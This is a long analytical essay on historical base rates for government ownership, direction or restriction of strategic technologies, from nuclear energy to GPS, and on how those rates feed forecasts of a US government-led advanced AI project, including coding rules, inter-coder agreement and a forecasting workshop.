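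The researcher should count the years in which a technology is both strategic and owned by private companies. American telephone companies leave the count in 1918, when the government took control of them, and return in 1919, when it gave them back. The atomic bomb is excluded because private companies never owned it, and steel counts only for the decades in which it was strategic. Strategic technologies that are still private today must be counted for all their qualifying years so far, or the estimated rate of nationalization will be too high.

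The weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. If both takeovers in the example happened during 40 technology-years of war, and none in the other 360, the wartime rate would be 2/40 = 0.05 per year, and the chance of a takeover over ten years of war would be 39%. The ten-year chance of 5% calculated from the average rate would be far too low for a long war and probably too high for peace.

Research on foreign investment gives good reason to doubt that the rate is constant. *Sovereign Defaults and Expropriations* (Qian, Eden and Kraay, 2012) found that expropriations, in which governments take property from its owners, are strongly persistent. *Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright, 2008) likewise found that they came in waves across much of the twentieth century. Someone estimating a rate for the next decade therefore needs to know whether a wave has begun, which a long-run average can't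 show.

### One technology in several countries

A single country supplies few takeovers, which is a reason to include other countries. If they are included, the natural unit for takeovers is one technology in one country, because each government decides about its own industry, and civil nuclear power shows how much those decisions can differ.

The US Congress made nuclear technology a government monopoly in 1946 and opened reactors to private ownership under licence in 1954. Private utilities went on to run most of the country's nuclear plants. The years in which the government could have nationalized the industry therefore start in the 1950s, and it never did so.

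France nationalized most of its electricity companies in 1946 and merged them into Électricité de France (EDF), which later built the country's nuclear plants. The nationalization should be classed as a case of electricity rather than nuclear power, because France had no nuclear power industry at the time. The government sold a minority of EDF's shares in 2005 and bought back full ownership in 2023. Counting the buyback as the nationalization of a private nuclear company would be a mistake, because the state had owned most of EDF throughout.

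In Japan, private utilities built and ran most of the nuclear plants. The government took majority control of one utility, Tokyo Electric Power, in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, and left the others private. Counting by firm would give several cases, one of them a takeover. If each case were a national industry, Japan would be a single case, and whether it counted as a nationalization would depend on the rule for partial takeovers.

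"Civil nuclear power" therefore has no single outcome unless the case names a country. The American case is useful for a forecast about the US government because the laws and institutions are similar, but it is only one case. Including France and Japan adds decades of experience, but it also mixes in governments that had different powers and different reasons to act.

### Counting expropriations across countries

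Researchers who study foreign investment have worked on these problems for decades. The most widely used dataset began with Stephen Kobrin, who counted "acts" of expropriation in developing countries. According to Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, an act is the forced divestment of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Kobrin avoided counting firms because they differ too much in size. In Kennedy's example, a count of firms would give 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka 233 times the weight of the huge International Petroleum Company in Peru.

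Kennedy objects to using countries as the unit to explain these acts, because political regimes make the decisions. Between 1960 and 1985, 28 regimes carried out 374 of the 598 acts, an average of about 13 each. The study covered more than 300 regimes in 79 countries, so the rest averaged fewer than one each, and an average over all regimes would describe neither group well. Most of the 28 had come to power by force in countries that depended heavily on foreigners, often because of colonial rule.

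Esberg and Perlman (2021), in *Covert Confiscation*, combined Kobrin's data with Michael Minor's extension to 1992 and Christopher Hajzler's extension to 2006. The combined dataset covers 628 acts in 89 countries over 47 years. It includes forced sales and coerced changes to contracts as well as formal nationalization, which accounts for a little over half of the acts. A forecaster who wants only transfers of ownership would have to remove many of the other acts.

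The list of acts doesn't supply a denominator. If all 89 countries were at risk for the full 47 years, there would be 4,183 country-years with an average of 0.15 acts in each, which implies a 78% chance of at least one act in a given country over ten years. But each act concerns one industry, so if each country had 20 industries with foreign owners (an invented figure), the chance for a given industry would be only about 7%. Both figures are too high for developing countries in general, because all 89 countries expropriated at least once. For part of their analysis, Esberg and Perlman add countries that never expropriated and keep only the years in which a country had a known stock of foreign investment.

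Trends are also hard to interpret without a denominator. Expropriations peaked in the 1970s and then fell sharply. One of Kobrin's explanations was that governments had already nationalized nearly all of the most sensitive industries, such as mining and oil, by 1976. If so, the number of acts could fall even if the remaining companies faced the same risk as before. Minor (1994) concluded from the decline that expropriation was unlikely to return in the near future, though Kennedy had warned two years earlier that it could. Esberg and Perlman's data show the number of acts rising again in the 2000s.

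Research on oil has a clearer set of countries at risk, but scholars still disagree about what counts as an event. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) studies 65 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and counts the founding of a national oil company as a nationalization. The founding is easy to date, but a state can found an oil company and leave production to private firms. Mahdavi's later book, *Power Grab*, separates state ownership from control of operations, as Bauerle Danzman explains in *Book Review Roundtable*.

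For Iran's oil, the date of the takeover, and so the number of years at risk, can differ by 22 years depending on the definition. Iran nationalized its oil in 1951, but after the 1953 coup foreign companies returned to run production until the shah took full control in 1973. John Duffield, another contributor to Bauerle Danzman's roundtable, adds that oil companies then largely kept Iran from selling its oil on the open market, so even control of production may be too narrow a test.

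The book's dataset covers 187 countries over 116 years, and Duffield counts about 60 nationalizations. If every country had been at risk throughout, a country's chance of nationalizing its oil industry over ten years would be about 3%. Only about 70 of the countries are major producers, and if all the nationalizations happened in those countries, the chance for a major producer would be about 7%. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because many countries had no oil industry for much of the period and others had already nationalized theirs. But excluding countries with little or no oil more than doubles the rate.

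These rates are a poor guide to takeovers of high-technology companies. They mostly concern foreign owners in developing countries, where resentment of colonial rule was a common motive, whereas the leading American AI companies are based in the country whose government might take them over. The assets also differ. An oil field stays in place when its owner leaves, but Tomz and Wright point out that a seized project loses much of its value if it needs a continuing supply of parts or managers from the former owner, who may refuse to provide them. Esberg and Perlman note that states may run technologically complex businesses less well than the former owners did.

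The nationalization rate for oil and mining companies probably overstates the risk for high-technology companies, which depend on scientists and engineers who can resign. The difference in risk may be smaller when a government takes over a domestic company, because the staff, suppliers and managers mostly live under that government's laws and have fewer ways to withhold their help than a foreign parent company does.

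## How should the outcome of each case be coded?

Coding "state control" as a plain yes or no leaves out too much. During the Second World War, the US government owned most of the country's synthetic rubber plants but paid private companies to run them. Coders may disagree about whether this counts as state control, depending on whether they check who owned the plants or who managed the workers. They need a codebook, a set of written rules for which facts to use.

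### Five labels that mix four questions

Five labels cover most American outcomes. Under a state monopoly, only the state may own or operate the technology. A government-owned, contractor-operated plant belongs to the state, but a private company runs it under contract. A chartered corporation is a company created by statute to run a technology, with private or mixed ownership and public duties. A regulated private firm owns and runs the technology under rules set by the state. In a release, the state or the one firm that holds a technology opens it to general use.

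These labels overlap. The American military owns the GPS satellites, and anyone with a receiver can use the signal for free, so GPS is both a state monopoly and a release. Two coders who had to pick one label could agree on every fact and still pick different ones.

It is safer to record four things separately: who owns the plants or equipment, who can order development or operation to start and stop, who gets access to the product, and how long each arrangement lasted. The table below shows what each label implies about the first three, but no label implies anything about duration.

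| Label | Owner | Power to start and stop | Access to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| State monopoly | State | State | Whoever the state chooses |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated plant | State | State, through the contract | Usually the state first |
| Chartered corporation | Private or mixed shareholders | The company, within its statute | Customers, on terms the state sets |
| Regulated private firm | Private shareholders | The company, if it holds any licence it needs | Customers |
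| Release | Could be anyone | Could be anyone | Everyone |

Each entry should cite a legal instrument, such as a statute, an executive order or a contract, so that readers can check it. Coders should record the powers the state held in law, and note separately whether it used them. The codings below use the strongest position that the state held for at least a year. Without a minimum duration, the army's seizure of an aircraft plant for a few weeks in 1941 would count the same as decades of public ownership.

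### Nuclear energy and satellites in the statutes

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of all US plants for producing fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country, including any that private researchers produced later. Another section, reprinted in the NSA's *New Laws*, revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

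The government's power to start and stop production was just as clear, because the act required the President to decide at least once a year how much material to produce. The Commission could distribute material for research, medicine and licensed uses, but could not give any recipient enough to build a weapon. It could also hire companies to run its plants, but they needed permission to subcontract and had to accept frequent inspections. The state therefore had a monopoly on ownership in the nuclear industry of the late 1940s, although contractors ran part of it.

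There was hardly any private industry for the government to take over, although the act looks like a nationalization because it promised "just compensation" to anyone who lost material or a patent. The codebook should record state ownership in this case, but not a transfer from private owners.

The end of the monopoly is harder to date. Congress opened reactors to private owners in 1954, but the fuel still belonged to the United States, and every licence to use it had to include that condition. According to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile, Congress removed the condition in 1964. State ownership under the 1946 act therefore lasted 8 years for reactors and 18 for their fuel.

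The US Code (2010) still described the government as the exclusive owner of all production facilities, except small research facilities, licensed plants and those of the United States Enrichment Corporation. Someone who missed these exceptions would record a 64-year monopoly.

For satellites, Congress instead authorized a for-profit company, later named Comsat. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* specified that the company would not be a government agency. The President appointed three of its 15 directors, with the Senate's consent. Communications companies such as AT&T elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The act reserved half the shares for the communications companies and limited any other shareholder to 10%.

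Comsat was therefore privately owned, but it is less clear who could start and stop its work. The company planned, built and ran the system. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved its technical design, its borrowing and any later share issues, and could require it to add facilities. A strict coder would say the company was in charge because it normally took the initiative. Another coder could reasonably disagree because the FCC could order the company to expand the system.

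Comsat's end date is also ambiguous. The aerospace company Lockheed Martin bought Comsat in 2000, but according to GovInfo's text of the US Code, the sections creating the corporation did not cease to have effect until 15 April 2005. A coder would use 2005 to track legal status and 2000 to track who ran the business.

### Coding the ten technologies

The next table codes the ten example technologies at three thresholds. "Owned" means the state owned the main plants or equipment. "Directed" means the state could order development or operation to start and stop, whether or not it was the owner. "Restricted" means the state set binding rules on who could make, sell, export or use the technology, or on what terms.

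| Technology | Strongest state position lasting at least a year | Legal instrument | Owned | Directed | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Ownership of plants and material, 1946–54 | Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite communications | Chartered corporation, from 1962 | Communications Satellite Act of 1962 | No | No, but debatable | Yes |
| Synthetic rubber | Ownership of plants run by contractors, 1942–55 | Wartime contracts; Rubber Producing Facilities Disposal Act of 1953 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
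| Telephony | Control of private companies, August 1918 to July 1919 | Joint resolution and presidential proclamation, July 1918 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft | Direction of wartime production, 1942–45 | Executive order creating the War Production Board, 1942 | No, but debatable | Yes | Yes |
| Semiconductors | Compulsory patent licensing, from 1956 | AT&T consent decree, 1956 | No | No | Yes |
| Electronic computing | Army contract for the ENIAC computer, 1943–46 | Contract with the University of Pennsylvania, 1943 | No | Yes | Yes |
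| Recombinant DNA | Safety rules for federally funded research, from 1976 | National Institutes of Health guidelines, 1976 | No | No | Yes, for funded work |
| GPS | Military ownership, from the 1970s | Defense Department programme; 1997 statute on civilian service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public-key cryptography | Export licensing, eased in 1996 and 2000 | Arms export regulations; executive order of 1996 | No | No | Yes |

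The 1918 takeover of the telephone system shows why ownership and direction need separate columns. When the Post Office took control, AT&T's shareholders kept their shares and its managers kept running the network. But the government could set rates and issue orders, and it compensated the companies. The arrangement lasted exactly twelve months, so it just meets the minimum duration.

The 1956 decree mainly affected access to technology. AT&T, whose laboratories had invented the transistor, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents without royalties to nearly anyone who asked, and to stay out of most business outside regulated communications. The government acquired no factories and did not direct AT&T's research, but it helped open semiconductor technology to competitors. A dataset that coded only ownership would miss this change.

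Aircraft are a debatable case because a federal agency, the Defense Plant Corporation, owned many of the factories built during World War II. The table lists aircraft as "no" because the manufacturers stayed private, but a coder who treated each factory as a case would count many as state-owned.

We can infer less from a "no" under ownership for public-key cryptography than for aircraft. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) argues that knowledge and other nonphysical assets are much harder to govern than physical ones, and that effective controls tend to focus on the latter. Once academics had published the mathematics of public-key cryptography, the state had no plant to buy or seize, so the "no" is little evidence of whether officials would have wanted to own the technology if they could.

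### How far the threshold moves the rate

The state owned three of the ten technologies, directed six and restricted all ten. The rate of "state control" is therefore 30%, 60% or 100%, depending on whether control means ownership, direction or restriction. The ten technologies are illustrations rather than a sample.

The coding of debatable cases affects the rates less than the choice of threshold does. Counting aircraft as state-owned raises the ownership rate from 30% to 40%, and counting Comsat as state-directed raises the direction rate from 60% to 70%. If recombinant DNA does not count as restricted, because the 1976 guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, the restriction rate falls to 90%. Even with all three changes, the rates still differ clearly between thresholds.

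Duration matters most at the middle threshold. If government control must last at least five years to count, the directed group's rate falls from 60% to 30%. All three state-owned technologies remain, because the government held nuclear plants for 8 years and rubber plants for 13, and still owns GPS. But telephony, aircraft and computing drop out, because the government directed each for less than four years, starting during a world war. The 60% rate therefore depends heavily on wartime emergencies.

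Coding each case only by its current status would lower the ownership rate to 10%. The state still owns the main equipment for only one of the ten technologies, GPS, if nuclear energy means power stations, most of which are private.

If nationalization strictly means that an established private industry passes permanently into state ownership, the rate for these ten cases is 0%. The government built its own nuclear plants, rubber plants and navigation satellites, and it returned the telephone companies to private control.

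### How published schemes draw the line

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, compares how the US government managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technologies. The government combined several policies for each technology. In aerospace, for example, the armed forces bought from private manufacturers while the government limited exports. In biotechnology, the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and left most civilian research to universities and companies, subject to safety rules.

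Allen and Chan's scheme keeps the policies for each technology together, which is useful for a policymaker choosing among approaches. It is harder to turn into a base rate, because "the aerospace approach" includes military purchasing, export limits and private ownership, and a forecaster would first have to decide which of these makes it a case of state control. Four cases are also too few to show which policies usually go together.

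Vermeer also uses four cases (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering), but asks mainly how well their governance worked. Vermeer counts governance as a failure when someone breaches existing controls and the result is broadly considered harmful, and credits nuclear governance with the absence of nuclear war since 1945 and the small number of states with nuclear weapons. These outcomes are important but separate from ownership, since a technology can be safe or cause harm whether the state or private companies own it.

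The analysis that estimated a 28% rate of US government control set its cutoff at half of the important decisions. Nobody has a list of the important decisions for each technology, so coders have to estimate the government's share. That is easy for the atomic bomb but much harder for a computer that a university designed under an army contract.

The same analysis gave fractional scores to technologies with several developers, which is how it reached 7.7 government-controlled cases out of 27.5. Fractions preserve information, but applying a 50% cutoff to them can change the total. Suppose the government made 40% of the decisions for each of ten technologies. Adding the scores gives 4 out of 10, or 40%, while applying the cutoff first gives 0%. A score of 0.4 could also mean that the coder is only 40% sure the government controlled the technology, so a codebook has to specify what its fractions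 mean.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines a USG-led project (one led by the US government) by two powers instead of the share of decisions. The government must decide when development starts and stops, and it must acquire the finished model, with the ability to deploy its own copy as it sees fit. Officials need not choose the training data or manage the engineers, and a company may keep a copy too.

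This threshold is in some ways lower than the word "project" suggests. Anderson-Samways and Delaney write that a law requiring companies to give the government a copy of any model with important military abilities could meet the definition if combined with a presidential power to halt training. The law alone would not be enough, because the government would not have directed the training. With both in place, a private company could pay for the model, hire the staff and do all the training, and the result might still count as USG-led.

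The table lists the workshop's five forms of USG-led project and participants' average forecast for each, under the same assumptions as the overall forecast of 34%.

| Form | What happens | Forecast | Would the government own the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% | Depends on the members |
| Private contractor | One private laboratory agrees to build the system under contract | 9% | No |
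| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does the whole project | 4% | Usually |
| Nationalization | The project starts in one private laboratory and finishes in one government laboratory | 4% | Usually, by the end |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one private laboratory to build the system | 3% | No |

The word "usually" appears in the entries because a laboratory also counts as governmental if officials form a majority of its management or board. The 34% forecast for a USG-led project depends on the threshold used. If the test were ownership of the laboratory, the forecast would be between 8% and 22%, because government laboratories and nationalization would account for about 8% and consortia could add up to 14 percentage points.

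The workshop also used "nationalization" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to cover only a transfer to the government partway through a single project. If the government took over a company before the final push to build the system began, the outcome would count as a government laboratory. If it took over three companies and merged them, the outcome would count as a consortium. None of the historical cases that participants saw was coded as nationalization, and one participant gave this as a reason for a low forecast. Because the category is so narrow, its absence from those cases is weaker evidence than it first appears.

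The two datasets also seem to differ on contractors. In the 28% analysis, contractors completed only 22% of the government-controlled innovations, while in the workshop's data, consortia and private contracts were the most common forms of USG-led project. Part of the difference may come from the cases, since the workshop used a larger list and removed innovations developed outside the United States. But the coding rules also differ: the 28% analysis counted people on the Manhattan Project as government employees whatever their other affiliations, whereas Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe the project as a model for a consortium.

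### Is control a matter of degree?

In their essay on soft nationalization, Cheng and Katzke argue that the line between regulating AI companies and nationalizing them will blur. They list 13 sets of policy measures, most of which run from light to intrusive. To influence a company's management, the government could place advisers in the company, then take seats on its board, and finally approve or appoint its executives. To limit who buys the technology, it could start by requiring companies to disclose their major customers and end by making a federal agency the only distributor.

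Cheng and Katzke expect that as the government's security concerns grow, it will combine such measures and take full ownership only as a last resort. They argue mainly that weaker measures should meet its security needs in nearly every scenario and that full ownership would be very costly. Several leading AI developers belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion and are closely tied to their parent companies' other businesses. Policymakers may also fear that the United States would lose its technological lead if competition were removed.

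The ten examples give this argument some support. The government directed twice as many technologies as it owned, and in 1918 it gained control of the telephone system without buying AT&T. Cheng and Katzke may well be right that ownership is unlikely, but the examples offer little evidence for the path they describe, in which control grows step by step until the state becomes the owner. The state owned nuclear plants, rubber plants and GPS because it had built or paid for them. Its control of the telephone companies rose sharply within weeks and ended a year later.

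Even if government control is a matter of degree, we still need a way to score forecasts. If someone gives a 70% chance that "government control over AI will grow", almost any new rule could prove them right. Anderson-Samways and Delaney rejected alternative definitions because they were either too vague or treated government leadership as continuous, which would have made numerical forecasts difficult. Their two-part test discards a lot of detail, but a panel could apply it by looking for the contract or legal order that gave the government each power.

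A forecaster can keep much of the detail by asking several yes-or-no questions with rising thresholds. They could ask whether the government will restrict who can use the most capable models, whether it will gain the power to start and stop their development, and whether it will own a majority of a company that builds them. If the definitions are nested, so that every case that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones, the probabilities must stay the same or fall at each step. The outcomes for the ten technologies are nested, with rates of 100% for restriction, 60% for direction and 30% for ownership.

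Legal documents can't settle every case, because some programmes are secret. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before the American academics who published them, but the agency did not reveal this until 1997. An international dataset compiled in 1990 would have recorded public-key cryptography as a purely academic invention.

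### Would two coders agree?

A good codebook should lead two people to the same answers when they work separately. The simplest check is the share of cases on which they agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance, especially if both usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each coder assigned labels at random but kept the same overall proportion of yeses. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

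Suppose Ana and Ben each code 30 technologies for state control. Both say yes to 6 and no to 18. Ana alone says yes to 4, and Ben alone says yes to 2. They agree on 24 of 30 cases, so pₒ = 0.80. Ana says yes to 10 cases in all and Ben to 8, which gives

pₑ = (10/30 × 8/30) + (20/30 × 22/30) ≈ 0.58

and κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.53. By a common rule of thumb, that is moderate agreement.

Ana's base rate is 33% and Ben's is 27%, but this gap understates how often they disagree, because some of their disagreements cancel out. The rate is 20% (6 in 30) if a case counts only when both coders say yes, and 40% (12 in 30) if one yes is enough. Publishing only Ana's 33% would hide that range.

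Kappa can mislead when the outcome is very rare, as nationalization is. Suppose Ana and Ben each find one nationalization among the 30 cases, but pick different ones. They agree on 28 cases, or 93%, yet kappa is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. The low figure is fair in one sense, since they agree on none of the positive cases, but kappa would rise to 1 if Ana switched to Ben's case. For rare outcomes, researchers should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements along with kappa.

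Plain kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. With ordered outcomes, a researcher can use weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between "restricted" and "owned" more than one between "directed" and "owned". Choosing the weights also takes judgement, so the researcher should fix them before comparing the codings.

Neither the workshop's report nor the 28% analysis reports how often coders agreed. The workshop did check whether participants understood its categories, by comparing the sum of each participant's forecasts for the five forms with their overall forecast. The two matched exactly for seven of the eleven participants, differed by one percentage point for three, and differed by eight points for the last. This suggests that most participants could use the categories consistently when forecasting, but it doesn't show that two people would classify the Manhattan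 Project or the first computers the same way.

Comparing the two datasets can't replace that test, because Anderson-Samways contributed to both, so they aren't independent. In a proper test, two people who had seen neither dataset would each code the cases using the codebook and the legal documents, and both sets of answers would be published.

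## What base rates have been calculated so far?

At least two research efforts have used past innovations to estimate how often the US government controls an important technology. An analysis of 27.5 innovations from around the world gave a rate of 28%. The forecasting workshop described in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* used a statistical tool to combine 35 American innovations and got 59%. Most of the gap probably arises because only the first dataset includes innovations from abroad. Different readings of history are unlikely to explain it, because the datasets share three categories of technology and one researcher, Bill Anderson-Samways.

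### The 28% estimate and its subgroups

The 28% analysis covers general-purpose technologies, dual-use technologies (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), and ambitious technologies that a scientific or engineering field had set out to build. Each case has a score from 0 to 1 for US government control. The automobile (1886), the laser (1960) and the first synthetic bacterial genome (2010) all score 0, while the first synthetic virus (2002) scores 1. The electronic computer scores 0.33 because several groups developed it under different arrangements.

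An innovation from another country normally scores 0, whatever that country's government did. The automobile came from Germany, so its score isn't evidence of how the US government treats American inventors. The 28% therefore measures how often the US government controls an important technology developed anywhere in the world.

The author also calculated rates for subgroups of the same cases.

| Cases | Number | Under US government control | Rate |
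|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Government control was about 1.8 times as common in war or cold war as in peacetime. The author counted only the two world wars and the Cold War as war, because America's other wars threatened the country less. Nearly all the war years therefore fall between 1914 and 1990, so anything else that changed around those dates could have contributed to the difference. The author still thinks war is the best explanation, because many of the wartime innovations were explicitly connected to the conflict.

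To apply these rates to AGI, the author combined them with a forecast from Metaculus, which at the time gave a 56% chance that AGI would arrive within ten years. In a cold war scenario, the next ten years all count as cold war and 70% of later years are peaceful. The rate for later years is 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35% ≈ 24%, and the overall rate is

0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 24% ≈ 30%

In a peaceful scenario, the next ten years and 80% of later years are peaceful, and the overall rate is 20%. The scenarios differ by only ten points because later years, which are similar in both, carry 44% of the weight. A forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive within ten years should directly use the rate for those years, which is 19% if they are peaceful and 35% if they are not. Relations with China therefore matter more when timelines are shorter.

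The cost comparison adjusts for the size of the economy. A project counts as high-cost if the same share of today's GDP would exceed a billion dollars. Only the spending of whoever finished the innovation counts, so a cheap laboratory result stays cheap even if it depended on decades of earlier research. The author did not know whether the final push to AGI would be expensive. But AI research already was, with the hardware for GPT-4 alone costing an estimated $780 million, so the author favoured giving high-cost cases somewhat more weight and suggested counting each one three times:

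(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31%

The weight of three was a guess, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. Counting each high-cost case ten times gives 35%, and ignoring the cheaper cases gives 38%.

Multiplying the two adjustments together would be a mistake. Wars prompt many of the most expensive projects, so the two subgroups probably share cases, and multiplying would count part of the same effect twice. A forecaster who expects AGI to be both expensive and developed during a cold war would need the rate for cases with both features. That rate would be based on very few projects, since only eight cases were high-cost.

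The author also checked for a long-run decline in government control, which would make the older cases less relevant. The author sorted the innovations by date into groups of three and found a peak around 1945 but no clear downward trend, though groups that small could hide a moderate decline.

A fall in America's share of the world's research spending could also lower the rate. The US Congressional Research Service reported a fall from 69% in 1960 to 31% in 2020, but the author traced the 69% to an apparent misreading of a chart that covered only the G7 countries. A new calculation, using seven of the ten largest economies in each period, gave a smaller fall, from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020. If America's share of important innovations fell in the same proportion, and its government controlled a constant fraction of them, a rate of 28% in 1961 would have fallen to 21% by 2020. This estimate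 is rough because research spending also pays for things like new skincare products.

### Thirty-five American innovations in five classes

For the workshop, Anderson-Samways and Delaney assembled a larger dataset from five existing lists. They took general-purpose technologies from *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The ambitious technologies came from Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report on when AGI might arrive. The dual-use technologies came from Williams-Jones, Olivier and Smith's review of research governance in Canada. The very expensive projects came from an archive of infrastructure costs by the writer Brian Potter, and the past AI systems came from a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI.

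They then removed every innovation developed wholly or partly outside the United States. The table shows what this and their other filters excluded, and how often the remaining cases met the workshop's two-part test for a USG-led project.

| Class | Left out | USG-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Everything before the Industrial Revolution; steam engine, factory system, railway, steamship, electricity, internal combustion engine, automobile, lean production, nanotechnology | 40% |
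| Ambitious technologies | Steam engine, periodic table, structure of DNA, DNA sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, antibiotics, Standard Model of physics | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Chlorine gas, sulfur mustard, mousepox enhancement, Human Genome Project, rational protein design, bird flu host-range research, nanotechnology | 57% |
| Megaprojects | Projects costing no more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
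| Past AI developments | Models from outside the US, with 1,000 citations or fewer, or not "historically significant" according to Epoch AI | 23% |

The exclusions shorten some of the lists drastically. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies, beginning with the domestication of plants. Only five remain: the airplane, mass production, the computer, the Internet and biotechnology. A rate of 40% means two of the five were USG-led, most likely the computer and the Internet, since the US military paid for early work on both.

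The smallest whole-number counts that produce the five rates are 2 of 5, 5 of 8, 4 of 7, 7 of 9 and 3 of 13. These add up to 42 entries for 35 innovations, so seven entries would be repeats. That is plausible because a technology can be both ambitious and dual-use. But the count of 5 of 8 for ambitious technologies is doubtful, because Davidson gave 11 examples and the organizers removed seven items. If each item was one example, only four remained, and a rate of 63% would require a fractional score, such as 2.5 out of 4.

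Davidson compiled the examples for a different purpose. Their median completion time, 75 years, helped to estimate the chance that AI researchers would succeed in a given year. Davidson warns that the list favours fields that succeeded, which is a serious problem for predicting whether AGI will arrive. The problem is smaller for predicting who will build it, because the workshop asked participants to assume that someone in the United States will. Failed projects would still matter to a forecaster who wanted to know who is likely to try, if governments and companies failed at different rates.

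The megaproject rate is the highest of the five and may be the least comparable to AI. Its threshold of 0.1% of GDP would be roughly $30 billion today, about 30 times the threshold for a high-cost project in the 28% analysis. Few private investors could have paid for projects of that size in the past. The data also come from an archive of infrastructure costs, and governments build a lot of infrastructure for reasons mostly unrelated to how hard it is to invent. These differences help explain why the most expensive cases have a rate of 78% in one dataset and 38% in the other.

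Past AI developments are the closest match to advanced AI in subject matter and have the lowest rate. Anderson-Samways and Delaney suggest that path dependence could make private developers likely to build future systems, because they built most of the earlier ones, but note that future AI progress may be very different from past breakthroughs.

### From five rates to one

A plain average of the five rates is 52%, but this doesn't account for the overlap between classes. The organizers instead gave participants an interactive tool based on linear regression. It estimated how much each feature, such as being dual-use or very expensive, changed the chance that a past innovation was USG-led, and used those effects to make a prediction for AI. Users could weight each feature by how relevant they thought it was. With every weight set to 1, the tool gave a 59% chance of a USG-led project, with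 a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

A regression can give a higher figure than the average because it adds effects. Suppose, for illustration, that the government leads 30% of ordinary innovations, being dual-use adds 15 percentage points, and being very expensive adds 20. The rate is then 45% for innovations that are only dual-use, 50% for those that are only expensive, and 65% for those that are both. Advanced AI has all five of the tool's features, so the prediction depends heavily on whether their effects actually add up this way.

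Davidson also had to combine unlike classes and decided against a formula. Davidson used four reference classes to derive limits and estimates for the chance of developing AGI in the first year of research, which ranged from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50. Davidson then rated how informative each class was and settled on about 1 in 300 by judgement. The workshop's tool has the advantage of letting anyone see how a change in weights affects the answer, but users still have to choose the weights by judgement, even if they set them all to 1.

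### What the forecasters did with the data

The organizers listed 82 possible participants, invited 26 and ended up with 11. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy who between them had experience in the Department of Defense, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory, the government's intelligence research agency and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

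They met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts forecast, see one another's answers and revise their own. IDEA lets participants continue to disagree and averages their final answers, rather than seeking a consensus as the original method does.

After some training in forecasting, each participant wrote down a forecast and the reasons for it. They then saw everyone else's forecasts under pseudonyms, followed by the historical data and the regression tool. A RAND facilitator led a discussion before the participants gave their final forecasts.

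Assuming that the system is American and arrives by the end of 2035, the average forecast for a USG-led project was 34%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, the ranges ran from 11% to 61%. The organizers checked the results with three other statistical methods, and none gave a dramatically different answer.

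Participants' reasons mostly concerned current politics rather than history. Three thought that competition with China could push the government to start a project. Four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and four thought that the system might arrive before a slow-moving government could act. One cited the government's long involvement in risky technologies, but another replied that it had led relatively few such projects since the Cold War. The 28% analysis found no clear decline, but it had too few recent cases to rule one out.

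The forecast for nationalization partway through a project was only 4%. Three participants thought the public and industry lobbyists would oppose it, and one worried that employees would resign in protest. Two thought the government was more likely to take over a company after seeing impressive results from a finished model. The 4% excludes such takeovers, so the overall chance of nationalization could be much higher.

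The participants departed even further from the historical record on who would control a government-led project. They gave a 46% chance that it would be the military or an intelligence agency, whereas the simple average across the historical classes is 77%. The organizers calculated that average after the workshop, so the participants never saw it.

Eight of the 11 participants wrote that the historical base rates had led them to raise their main forecast. Those who named a reference class mentioned megaprojects most often. But the changes were small, and participants who started well above or below the others mostly stayed there, as initial forecasts explained 90% of the variation in final ones (R² = 0.9). R² doesn't measure the size of the changes, since it would be 1 even if everyone had added exactly ten points. The average width of participants' uncertainty intervals also hardly changed,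 going from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points.

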